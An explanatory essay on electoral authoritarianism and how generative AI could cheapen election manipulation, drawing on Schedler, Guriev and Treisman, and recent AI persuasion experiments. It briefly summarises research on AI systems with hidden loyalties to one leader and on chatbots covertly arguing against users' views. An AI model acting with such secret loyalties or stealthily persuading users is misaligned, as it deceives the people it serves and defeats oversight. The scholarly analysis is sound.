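# Electoral authoritarianism and AI-enabled manipulation of elections

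## What electoral authoritarianism is and how its elections are manipulated

Electoral authoritarianism, or electoral autocracy, is rule through regular multiparty elections that severely and systematically violate minimal democratic norms. Opposition parties are legal, and they campaign and win seats, but the government controls the contest so heavily that the result cannot count as a free choice. Russia, Egypt and Singapore are standard examples. By most counts, this is now the most common kind of dictatorship. Its rulers have recently gained access to generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. How useful it is to them depends on how they manipulate elections without it.

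Authoritarian regimes that held multiparty elections, including Mexico's, existed in the 1960s and 1970s (Diamond 2002, *Thinking About Hybrid Regimes*), and they multiplied after the Cold War. *Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way 2010) attributes their spread to the end of superpower subsidies and to the political conditions that Western governments began to attach to their aid, which gave rulers of poor countries good reason to adopt the outward forms of democracy. *The Menu of Manipulation* (Schedler 2002) argues that these regimes should be classified as "instances of authoritarian rule", not as the emerging democracies many scholars at first took them to be.

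Schedler sorts regimes into four types. Liberal democracies hold free and fair elections and also have the rule of law, accountable government and an honest bureaucracy. Electoral democracies also hold free and fair elections but fall short on the other three. Electoral authoritarian regimes hold elections that fail minimal democratic norms but matter enough that both government and opposition have to care about them. Closed authoritarian regimes hold no multiparty elections that anyone needs to take seriously. Schedler's *The Logic of Electoral Authoritarianism*, the opening chapter of a 2006 volume, defines the boundary between the last two types more precisely. An electoral authoritarian regime opens both the post of chief executive and the national legislature to multiparty elections under universal suffrage. This definition excludes apartheid South Africa and monarchies that elect only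 a parliament.

Rulers hold these elections to gain legitimacy at home and abroad. Schedler writes that their dream is to "reap the fruits of electoral legitimacy without running the risks of democratic uncertainty". These aims conflict, because tighter control makes victory more certain but the election less credible.

### The chain of democratic choice

Drawing on the democratic theorist Robert Dahl, Schedler lists seven conditions that an election must meet to be democratic. He arranges them as links in a chain, running from what voters choose to what happens after they choose, and identifies two tactics that break each link. These fourteen tactics make up the menu of manipulation.

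The first requirement is empowerment, which means that the vote must fill offices that hold real power. A ruler can let people vote for minor offices while keeping the important ones out of reach (reserved positions), as Taiwan's did with local elections until the early 1990s. Elected officials may also have no control over whole areas of policy (reserved domains), an arrangement the military imposed in Guatemala in the late 1980s and in Chile after Pinochet.

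Voters also need a choice of parties and candidates that are free to organize and compete. Rulers have excluded opponents by murder or attempted murder, in Togo in 1991 and Armenia in 1994, but disqualification is much more common. Presidents in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia used custom-made nationality clauses to keep their most serious rivals from running. Rulers can also fragment the opposition, letting opponents run but keeping them divided. Daniel arap Moi in Kenya harassed or bribed the leaders of new parties until the parties split. Alberto Fujimori in Peru secured an extreme form of proportional representation for Congress, which gave small parties little reason to unite.

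The third link, free demand, requires that voters can form their preferences by learning about the choices from more than one source. Rulers prevent this through repression, by denying opponents the right to speak, assemble or travel, and through unfairness, which nearly always means unequal access to money and media. Levitsky and Way give several examples. Private television stations in Fujimori's Peru signed contracts with the intelligence service and received up to $1.5 million a month for limiting their coverage of the opposition. In Ukraine under Leonid Kuchma, the head of the presidential administration sent the major stations orders on how to cover events. Mexico's ruling party admitted to spending 13 times as much as its two main rivals combined in the 1994 election. Propaganda, whether produced by people or by AI, also affects how voters form their preferences.

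Inclusion means universal suffrage. Disenfranchising people by law has become very hard to defend, and even tough electoral autocracies commonly grant everyone the vote. Schedler sees informal disenfranchisement growing instead. At its worst, it means driving people out, as in the early 1990s persecution of black Mauritanians who did not speak Arabic. Officials can also do it quietly, by deleting names from the voter rolls or by applying formally universal identification rules in a discriminatory way.

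Once voters have made up their minds, they must be able to vote without pressure. This link is called insulation, and the secret ballot is meant to protect it. Coercion breaks it, as when Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe used systematic violence in 2000. So does corruption through vote buying, which usually targets the poor and worried reformers in the Philippines and Mexico.

Votes must also be counted honestly and weighted equally, a condition called integrity. Fraud can occur at any stage from registration to the final tally, and opposition parties alleged it in at least half of 81 protested elections worldwide in the 1990s. Institutional bias can legally produce much the same effect. In Mexico, for example, a "governability clause" let the ruling party keep its legislative majority with little more than a third of the vote.

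Irreversibility, finally, requires that the winners take office, govern and finish their terms. Under tutelage, the winners hold formal powers but unelected actors make the decisions, as the military did in Portugal after the 1974 revolution. In a reversal, a coup stops the winners from taking office or removes them before their terms end. Military intervention ended the electoral cycle in Azerbaijan in 1993 and in Côte d'Ivoire in 1999. A ruler who reverses an election in this way moves from electoral to closed authoritarianism.

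Schedler compares the whole chain to multiplication by zero. Suppose each of the seven links is scored from 0 to 1, and a country bans the opposition but does everything else well. Adding the scores gives six out of seven, which makes the country look like a partial democracy. Multiplying them gives zero, which Schedler considers the right result because an honest count doesn't help people who had only one party to vote for. A ruler therefore needs to break only one link and can pick whichever is easiest or least visible. Schedler (2006), in *Patterns of Repression and Manipulation*, describes Singapore's government as stifling speech and association and relying on discriminatory electoral rules, while leaving the count alone.

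Multiplying the scores for the seven links is difficult because, as the 2002 essay concedes, no country meets the norms perfectly. Running for office costs money everywhere, and every electoral system disadvantages someone. A country that scores 0.9 on all seven links gets a product of about 0.48, so seven small flaws cut its democracy score by about half. If any breach at all counted as a zero, there would be no democracies. The rule avoids this because only a "gross" violation sets a link to zero. But the multiplication then settles less than it seems to, since the hard part is deciding which violations are gross, and for that Schedler offers "context-sensitive judgment rather than precise measurement". He illustrates vote buying with the Philippines and Mexico but calls both countries new democracies in the same sentence, so some vote buying evidently does not set the link to zero. The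 rule is most useful for preventing good conduct at one link from excusing a serious abuse at another, but it does not locate the border between the two kinds of regime.

### When the incumbent can lose

Electoral autocracies differ in how secure their rulers are. Schedler distinguishes competitive regimes, where rulers are insecure and elections are real contests, from hegemonic ones, where rulers are invincible and elections are for show. A few percentage points gained through propaganda or fraud may decide the election in a competitive regime, but in a hegemonic one they mostly enlarge a victory that nobody doubted.

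Levitsky and Way use a narrower category, "competitive authoritarianism", for civilian regimes in which the opposition uses democratic institutions to contest seriously for power but incumbents abuse the state to tilt the contest. They call this competition "real but unfair". The category included 33 regimes in 1995 and excludes Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which are electoral authoritarian in the broad sense. Their standard for democracy is demanding because it adds a reasonably level playing field to the usual criteria. Botswana counted as competitive authoritarian because of its ruling party's hold on money and media, even though voting and counting were fairly clean. Fraud in these regimes is also limited. In Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, it came to about 10 per cent of the vote, which was enough to change the result but not enough to make voting pointless.

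Incumbents in such regimes do sometimes lose elections. Adam Przeworski and his collaborators proposed that a regime should not be classified as democratic if its ruling party never loses. This is a sensible ground for suspicion, but Levitsky and Way argue convincingly that a defeat does not prove a regime was democratic. The opposition victories they list under competitive authoritarianism include Zambia in 1991, Belarus, Malawi and Ukraine in 1994, and Kenya in 2002. In Malawi, the new president, Bakili Muluzi, took over the state's control of broadcasting, and a journalist complained that the airwaves had merely changed names. Belarus grew steadily more authoritarian under Alexander Lukashenka, who won the 1994 election.

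A regime that rigs elections can still lose one if it lacks control of the state. Schedler's 2006 chapter summarises Lucan Way's argument that this happened in Belarus, Moldova and Ukraine in the years after the Soviet collapse. Presidents there were willing to manipulate elections, but they could not count on the security forces to suppress dissent or on local officials to coerce voters and stuff ballot boxes. Turnover of this kind is authoritarian failure. The defeat shows that the manipulation was insufficient, but not how much of it took place.

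### What an election result can reveal

The same chapter reduces the difficulty of studying these elections to one line:

v = p × i

Here v is the official vote, p is what citizens prefer and i is the integrity of the election. When i equals 1, the result matches citizens' preferences, and any other value distorts them. Only v can be observed, so an official result of 60 per cent for the ruling party could mean that 60 per cent of voters preferred it, or that 40 per cent did and manipulation multiplied that share by 1.5.

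Outside evidence narrows the range but doesn't settle the matter. Some manipulation is public, such as a discriminatory election law or the removal of a candidate from the ballot. But vote buying, intimidation and the doctoring of voter lists involve many people who try to leave no trace. Peru is an exception because Fujimori's regime videotaped its own dealings, and the public could inspect the tapes after it fell. Opinion surveys help estimate p, but people who live under an authoritarian government may not tell an interviewer what they think.

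Schedler observes that authoritarian rule distorts how people form their preferences as well as how they express them. A ruler who controls television may therefore win an honest count by shaping voters' preferences beforehand. An honest count is no evidence that voters formed their views freely. Measuring the effect of propaganda would require knowing how the same people would have voted without it, and election results don't contain that information.

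Researchers who want to classify regimes can work around the missing variables in two ways. They can treat election results as evidence of authoritarianism, as the alternation rule does, and accept that they will sometimes mistake rule by a party that is simply popular for a dictatorship. Or they can collect every kind of evidence and make an overall judgment, which Schedler prefers. He suggests counting as electoral autocracies all regimes that hold multiparty elections for executive and legislature and have average Freedom House ratings between four and six. Freedom House is an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties from one (best) to seven. Schedler concedes that nobody quite knows what a given score means.

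### Counts, and the quarrel over them

By Schedler's count, 58 of 151 countries (38.4 per cent) were electoral autocracies in 2001 and 25 were closed regimes. The count leaves out Western Europe, Japan and the Pacific island states, which raises the percentage. Schedler adjusted Diamond's classification and classed all but three of the regimes Diamond had found ambiguous as authoritarian, preferring to err in that direction.

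The latest figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that pools the ratings of thousands of country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 electoral autocracies at the end of 2025, just under a third of the 179 countries covered, with 46 per cent of the world's population. The similarity to the figure of 58 is not meaningful, because the methods and the sets of countries differ. The rise in closed autocracies, the category below electoral autocracies, from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025 is more informative. The boundary with democracy is uncertain. Given the margin of error, eight of the 57 might be democracies, and 13 countries classed as democracies might be autocracies. The category also includes both Russia and Hungary, so it combines rulers who can lose elections with rulers who cannot.

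Jonas Schmid, writing in the journal *Democratization* in 2025, argues that whether a country counts as an electoral autocracy depends heavily on the definition and measure a researcher adopts. In *A 'cat-dog' called electoral autocracy*, the political scientist Adrián del Río compared four well-known datasets for the years 1980 to 2002 and found agreement of 0.34 on an index where 1 is complete agreement. The datasets differ partly because two are based on the quality of elections and the other two on who makes up the ruling coalition. Yet agreement reached only 0.56 within the first pair and 0.65 within the second, so scholars who share a concept of electoral autocracy still disagree about which countries fit it. At least three of the four datasets agreed on just 23 of 96 countries, with Cameroon, Malaysia and Singapore the clearest cases.

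The datasets sometimes contradict each other. The Loop's *Before categorising autocracies, we need to count them accurately* gives the example of South Korea, which Boix, Miller and Rosato classify as a democracy in 1960 and an autocracy in 1961, while Geddes, Wright and Frantz classify it the other way round.

Hungary, which voted in April 2026, is a current case. According to Swissinfo, V-Dem classifies the country as an electoral autocracy, Freedom House rates it "partly free" and the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a "flawed democracy". The three bodies use different criteria, so their labels do not strictly contradict one another, but only V-Dem's clearly identifies Hungary as an autocracy.

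## What theory predicts when AI makes manipulation cheaper

To predict what AI will change, we need to group tactics by the kind of work they involve, rather than by the link of the chain they break, as Schedler's menu does. Propaganda, smears, spying on activists and picking out names to strike from the voter rolls are mostly information work, for which rulers used to hire writers, informers and clerks. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) cites estimates that China employed two million people to police the internet and that paid commentators wrote a fifth of all Chinese comments online. AI can do much of that work for a small fraction of the wage bill.

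Other tactics depend on someone with authority or force. A judge has to disqualify the candidate, police have to break up the rally, and election officials have to sign the false tally. AI can draft the ruling or suggest plausible figures, but a person still has to sign, and may refuse or talk later. AI also doesn't make it cheaper to buy media owners' cooperation, as Fujimori did when he paid Peruvian television stations.

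Most tactics mix the two kinds of work:

| Tactic | Work that AI can take over | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and smears | Writing, translating, making video, tailoring messages | Control of the channels that reach voters |
| Monitoring opponents | Reading messages, recognising faces, ranking suspects | Police willing to make arrests |
| Purging voter rolls | Matching records, guessing who votes for the opposition | Officials who delete the names, courts that let it stand |
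| Vote buying and intimidation | Choosing targets | Brokers who pay or threaten |
| Disqualifying candidates | Searching for a legal pretext | Judges or election commissioners |
| Falsifying the count | Choosing believable numbers | Officials at many polling stations |

Research on digital authoritarianism, rulers' use of digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people, also starts from costs. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, point out that states spied on their citizens long before AI, but AI sharply reduced the money and labour needed to do it on a large scale. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a journal special issue, adds that AI lets autocracies control people less conspicuously and with less open coercion. It is harder to predict what a ruler will do with the savings, because that depends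 on how the tools interact.

### How an informational autocracy works

The best-developed theory of how authoritarian rulers use manipulation concerns informational autocracy, in which a ruler survives mainly by convincing the public that he is competent. Guriev and Treisman's examples include Orbán's Hungary, Putin's Russia and Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore. The theory is meant to explain a decline in violence by dictators. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2018) reports that among dictators who lasted at least five years, 58 per cent of those who took office in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took office in the 2000s.

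In the model, a leader is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite with access to independent media knows which. The public has to judge from its own living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite manages to publish. Good economic years are more common under a competent leader. If the public concludes that the leader is incompetent, it overthrows him.

In a good year, an incompetent ruler can pass for a competent one who has had bad luck. He gives the public only what a competent leader could provide in a bad year and spends the rest on manipulation. This works because people see their own living standards but not how much the country produced. He can spend the money on propaganda, censoring the elite, buying its silence, or police. But he can't spend so much that living standards fall below the bad-year level, because that would reveal his incompetence.

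To survive, the ruler in the model needs the public to find his propaganda convincing and to hear nothing damaging from the elite. Each does little for him without the other, so propaganda reinforces both censorship and bribery. Censorship and bribery are substitutes, since a critic who has already taken money to keep quiet doesn't need to be censored. The ruler turns to repression only when the other tools can't keep him in power, and visible violence shows the public that those tools have failed.

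### What cheaper propaganda does to the other tools

One might expect a ruler with cheap propaganda to need less of everything else. Guriev and Treisman find that it makes the elite more expensive to buy. If the propaganda is weak, the ruler will probably fall anyway, and members of the elite lose little by taking a small payment. If it is convincing, their testimony is the main thing that could still bring him down, and they want more for withholding it. In simplified notation, the chance that a ruler who bribes the elite survives a good year is

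b / (q + a)

Here b is the money he has diverted, q is the cost of propaganda that is certain to convince, and a is the price of the elite's silence when propaganda is certain to convince. Even if q falls to almost nothing, a remains. For a ruler who censors the elite instead, the chance is

b² / (4qk)

where k is the cost of blocking every critical message.

Suppose, as an invented example, that b is 8, a is 20, k is 8 and convincing propaganda at first costs 20. The ruler spends 4 on propaganda and 4 on bribes, and has a 20 per cent chance of surviving. AI then cuts the cost of propaganda to 5. If he went on bribing, the elite would take 6.4 of his 8, and his chance would rise to 32 per cent. He does better to keep spending 4 on propaganda and move the other 4 from bribes to censorship, which gives him a 40 per cent chance. Guriev and Treisman conclude more generally that cheaper propaganda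 makes bribery less likely and censorship more likely.

Cheaper propaganda can help an incompetent leader only up to a point, because citizens in the model know how cheap it has become. Suppose that half of all potential leaders are competent, and that the economy does well in 80 per cent of years under a competent leader and 40 per cent under an incompetent one. Revolt is costly, so citizens attempt it only if they put the probability that their leader is competent below 40 per cent. They observe bad-year living standards, convincing propaganda and no criticism. Under a competent leader, this combination occurs in 20 per cent of years. Under an incompetent leader with a 75 per cent chance of faking the messages, it occurs in 30 per cent of years, so the probability that this leader is competent is exactly 40 per cent. If faking gets any easier, citizens revolt even though all the news they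 receive is good.

In a version of the model with many possible economic outcomes, the effect is gradual. As propaganda gets cheaper, people discount it, and an incompetent ruler spends less on manipulation in total and more on living standards, contrary to the usual fear about AI. This result depends heavily on citizens noticing the change and adjusting to it. They may well not do so in the first years of a new technology, and during that time the ruler would keep the whole benefit of cheaper propaganda.

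If propaganda did become so cheap that citizens stopped believing it, the model allows for some repression to return. Guriev and Treisman show that a limited investment in police can keep a ruler in power when the other tools can't, because citizens will put up with a leader they trust less if revolt is harder. They do not apply this result to falling propaganda costs, but doing so would take only a small extension of their argument.

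These predictions need some care when applied to elections, because in the model citizens remove rulers by revolt, and voting demands much less of them. People should therefore turn against the incumbent sooner when they doubt the good news, provided the election can remove the incumbent. The propaganda in the model also only praises the ruler, whereas much electoral propaganda attacks the challenger. By the model's logic, smears should let the ruler pay the elite less for its silence, since its members give up less by keeping quiet if the alternative looks bad too.

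Which tools are substitutes and which are complements can also change. If some members of the elite have scruples about taking bribes and others don't, the ruler can censor the scrupulous and bribe the rest, so bribery and censorship rise together. If messages reach the public garbled, a single good signal may be enough to keep the ruler in power, and propaganda can then replace censorship. The prediction that cheap propaganda brings more censorship therefore holds in the basic model but not in general.

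### Whether tactics work like organ pipes

Schedler raised the same question in 2002 without any formal theory: if a ruler can break any link of the chain, must the use of some tactics rise when the use of others falls? His one worked example is Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). In the early 1980s, under pressure to democratize, the party first used fraud to stop the opposition's gains. As electoral reforms made fraud harder, it relied more on its privileged access to state money and the media. When the media opened up as well, local party bosses turned to intimidation and vote buying, mostly without effect. Schedler did not know whether other countries follow this sequence, but Mexico does show that one tactic can replace another without being as effective.

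In Mexico, reform made the preferred tactic more expensive, whereas AI makes one tactic cheaper. An invented example shows how that might play out. An incumbent needs to gain 6 percentage points and can get x of them by persuasion and y by fraud, at a total cost of

p·x² + y²

where p is the price of persuasion. The squares mean that each further point costs more than the last, since the most easily persuaded voters and the safest ballot boxes come first. With p = 1, the cheapest mix is 3 points of each, at a cost of 18. If AI cuts p to 0.2, the cheapest mix is 5 points of persuasion and 1 of fraud, and the cost falls to 6. An incumbent who kept on spending 18 could gain 10.4 points instead.

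But the opposition can use AI too. Suppose its own cheap persuasion widens the gap from 6 points to 10. The incumbent's best mix is then about 8.3 points of persuasion and 1.7 of fraud. The cost rises back to about 16.7, which wipes out nearly all of the saving, but fraud stays well below the original 3 points.

The example behaves like Schedler's organ because it assumes that a percentage point gained by persuasion can replace one gained by fraud. That assumption may be wrong. If months of propaganda have convinced people that the ruler is popular, a false result of 55 per cent looks believable and fewer people protest. Persuasion then makes fraud safer, so a ruler who can persuade people cheaply might commit more fraud.

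### When rivals can persuade cheaply too

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks how elites would shape public opinion if they could. In the simplest case, there is a single elite, and circumstances determine which of two policies it wants in each period. It needs majority support to enact that policy. It can shift opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose 80 per cent of people support one policy and the elite now wants the other. If it acts at all, it moves opinion towards an even split and never past it, because it may want the first policy again next period and an evenly divided public is the least costly to move either way. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull" and shows that it works faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

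When two opposed elites take turns in power, an even split in public opinion is just as convenient for the rival. The elite in office may therefore push opinion so far to one side that its rival won't find it worth reversing, a position Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". Suppose winning is worth 1 and moving a share d of the public costs 10d². The rival would be willing to move up to 32 per cent of the public, so a majority of 82 per cent is safe. If the cost falls to 4d², the rival would be willing to move up to half the public, and only unanimity is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, opinion returned to an even split when persuasion was cheap.

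The model assumes majority rule, not autocracy, and its two elites alternate in power on a fixed timetable, so public opinion decides policy but never who governs. An incumbent in an electoral autocracy cares mainly about staying in power, which an evenly divided electorate threatens. The polarization pull therefore predicts such a ruler's behaviour poorly. The semi-lock predicts it better, since incumbents want a lead too large for the opposition to reverse. When persuasion is cheap for everyone, no lead is large enough, so the incumbent has a strong reason to keep the opposition from reaching voters, which again points towards censorship.

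### Whether a cheap signal still shows strength

Rulers may also manipulate elections for reasons other than winning. Alberto Simpser, in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* (2013), observed that many cheat openly and by wide margins when they would have won anyway. He explained this as a display of strength. Officials, business owners and opposition supporters conclude from a crushing victory that resistance is pointless, and they behave accordingly after the election. Guriev and Treisman treat visible violence in almost the opposite way, as a sign that the ruler is in trouble. Simpser has in mind an audience that is asking whether the ruler is in control, while Guriev and Treisman have in mind one that is asking whether he governs well.

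A display of strength is convincing only if a weak ruler couldn't manage it. Stuffing ballot boxes across a whole country takes thousands of obedient officials, and onlookers want to know whether officials obey. A small team with a modest budget can produce a flood of AI-generated videos, so the videos aren't evidence that the police or the civil service obey the ruler. Rulers who cheat to display strength would therefore have reason to keep using fraud that requires many officials, however cheap persuasion became. A landslide won by AI propaganda might still intimidate people, but only if they attributed it to the ruler's power.

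### Replacing the people rulers depend on

For Schedler, the "ultimate arbiters" of authoritarian elections are the military, who can stop the game by force, and the citizens, who can subvert it with their votes. Post-Soviet presidents learned how much this matters when they could not rely on their security forces or local officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove a leader's dependence on other people. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can resign or leak. If AI systems did their work, a leader would need only the systems to obey. The paper warns about AI built to be loyal to one person, secret loyalties hidden in systems that everyone else trusts, and a small group having sole access to the most capable AI.

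The argument is strongest for desk work. If software can pick which names to purge from the voter rolls, fewer people have to know about the purge and fewer can expose it. The argument is harder to apply to citizens, because an election still needs them to vote. A ruler who no longer needed people's cooperation as soldiers, officials or workers would have little reason to let them vote in a contested election, and the regime would drift into closed authoritarianism. So Davidson and colleagues describe how electoral authoritarianism might end more than how its rulers might win elections.

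Others reply that AI can also mislead the rulers who rely on it. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that autocrats already struggle to find out what people think, because critics keep quiet and subordinates flatter. A system trained on censored posts and answers given out of fear will repeat the same distortions and make them look objective. Some observers have since claimed that Fidesz, Hungary's ruling party, came to believe its own propaganda. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* presents a related formal model in which a government limits censorship so that it can tell when it needs to repress. AI makes censorship cheaper, but a ruler who censors still loses information.

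Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, take China as the hardest test. Recorded incidents of dissent there kept rising as digital control grew, and in 2022 protests against COVID lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship. Unpaid wages and seized land still make people angry, whether or not they can post about it. This is limited evidence because nobody knows how many protests there would have been without the surveillance, and Carrozza and colleagues concede that it may have prevented some. China is also a closed regime, with no contested national election in which people could express the same anger.

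Carrozza and colleagues are more worried about countries that are only partly authoritarian, which can now buy surveillance systems ready-made instead of spending decades building them. But they also say that control in China rests on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. If the cameras work there because of those people, a government that buys only the cameras will gain much less control from them.

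## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Theorists can work out what a ruler would do with cheap, convincing propaganda, but it takes experiments to find out whether AI propaganda convinces anyone. These experiments concern one link of Schedler's chain, the free formation of preferences. Researchers expose some people to a message but not others, then compare the two groups. The difference between the groups is the persuasion effect.

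In early work on written text, Goldstein and colleagues showed in 2024 that AI-written propaganda articles could change readers' minds. Researchers have since tested conversation, which is more persuasive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK, in which chatbots moved opinions on political issues by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That was 41 to 52 per cent more than a single written message did. Including many facts made the replies more persuasive, while tailoring them to the person made little difference.

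### Against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive and professional persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did.

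| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more participants' opinions shifted, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Whether participants felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were false. This difficulty in noticing false claims would help a ruler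 who has a bad record to defend.

When the researchers questioned participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An incumbent would therefore need to hold these conversations shortly before polling day, or keep repeating them.

### From opinions to votes and actions

Chatbots seem less persuasive about candidates than about policies. David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 2,306 participants in the American study, according to Nature Asia. Smithsonian magazine reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump. The effects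 in Canada and Poland were larger. The American shifts are well below those on policy issues, which party loyalty may explain, although the candidate and policy experiments used different models.

Chatbots that agreed with a voter strengthened the voter's preference. However, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that on issues such as housing and immigration, conversations with AI made people less confident of their views for up to 21 days, but attempts to make them more confident failed. If the second result is more general, AI is better suited to discouraging opposition voters than to building devotion to the ruler.

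In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether conversations with an AI led people to sign real petitions. The 14,779 participants, all adults in the UK, talked with an AI for about seven minutes and could then sign a petition, for example on nuclear disarmament, by giving their name and email address on a separate website. In the first study, participants the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had a neutral chat. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The conversations that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. In the second study, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign.

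The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An incumbent with many passive supporters could gain votes this way without changing anyone's mind. But participants signed within minutes of the conversation and with almost no effort, whereas a vote may be weeks away.

Results on giving money are mixed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) found that people rated AI advisers more convincing than human ones, yet gave the same amounts whether they had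 advice from an AI, a person or no one. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because advising is different from fundraising.

### Covert persuasion

In all the experiments that found large effects, people had agreed to a conversation and the AI argued openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. It divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or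 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. The effect on an election depends on how many voters the chatbot reaches. A ruler who controlled the chatbot that everybody used could expect to gain about 1 point from covert persuasion. Open conversations, with an effect of 21 points, would gain about as much if one voter in twenty agreed to have one. If one in five agreed, the gain would be about 4 points, enough to decide a close election. Both estimates are generous, because they assume that votes shift as easily as views on an economic policy and that the people who agree to talk are as persuadable as paid participants. But eight weeks is short compared with the years a ruler may control what people read, and nobody has measured whether a 1-point effect accumulates.

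### Whether people discount what an AI tells them

The experiments only partially support Guriev and Treisman's assumption that citizens discount cheap propaganda. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling participants about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the study's 60 British issues. A plain label had little effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), where an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, an explicit warning made no detectable difference. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), it did not matter whether participants thought the model was American or Chinese. People can discount an AI's arguments when someone tells them its purpose, but a ruler has no reason to do so.

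In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) presented 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK with descriptions of campaign outreach, varying whether a human or an AI conducted it and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. In both countries, respondents found AI outreach less acceptable and less beneficial than human outreach, thought it a greater threat to their autonomy, trusted the organisation behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. The study did not find this penalty for AI in respondents' willingness to take part in the conversation.

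These are reactions to a description, so persuasion effects could still be large among people who do take part. The penalty also depends on people knowing who is responsible. An incumbent can hide its role by working through outlets and accounts that look independent, and can use state television to publicize the opposition's use of AI.

### What the models refuse to do

Developers' limits restrict how rulers can use commercial AI, but those limits are weak for fake pictures. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports a retest of six image generators for the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, which found real safety improvements at only one company.

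Refusals can also serve a government. China requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models with requests that were identical except for one political feature. Models from Chinese developers refused requests about China much more often than requests about a foreign or fictional country. Requests for help mobilising people were refused more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Research on Chinese social media had similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people.

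The models apply this distinction less carefully than the censors did, and also refuse some plain criticism. The strictest models are not the hardest to get around. Liu and colleagues can't say whether regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese and American developers also differ in training data and methods.

These models' refusals protect China, so an incumbent elsewhere who adopted one would gain little from them unless someone retrained the model to treat his own country as sensitive. If that happened, the opposition would lose a source of information and cheap help with organising.

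### Whether the results carry over to an electoral autocracy

None of these persuasion experiments took place under authoritarian rule, and no other AI persuasion experiment is known to have done so. Fear of the authorities makes such experiments harder, but probably not impossible. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) points out that scholars routinely survey people in non-democratic countries, including China and Iran, on sensitive political subjects, and that they can ask questions indirectly to reduce false answers. Another difficulty is that participants who have just heard a chatbot praise the president may conclude that praise is the safe answer, and the researcher would then mistake obedience for a change of mind.

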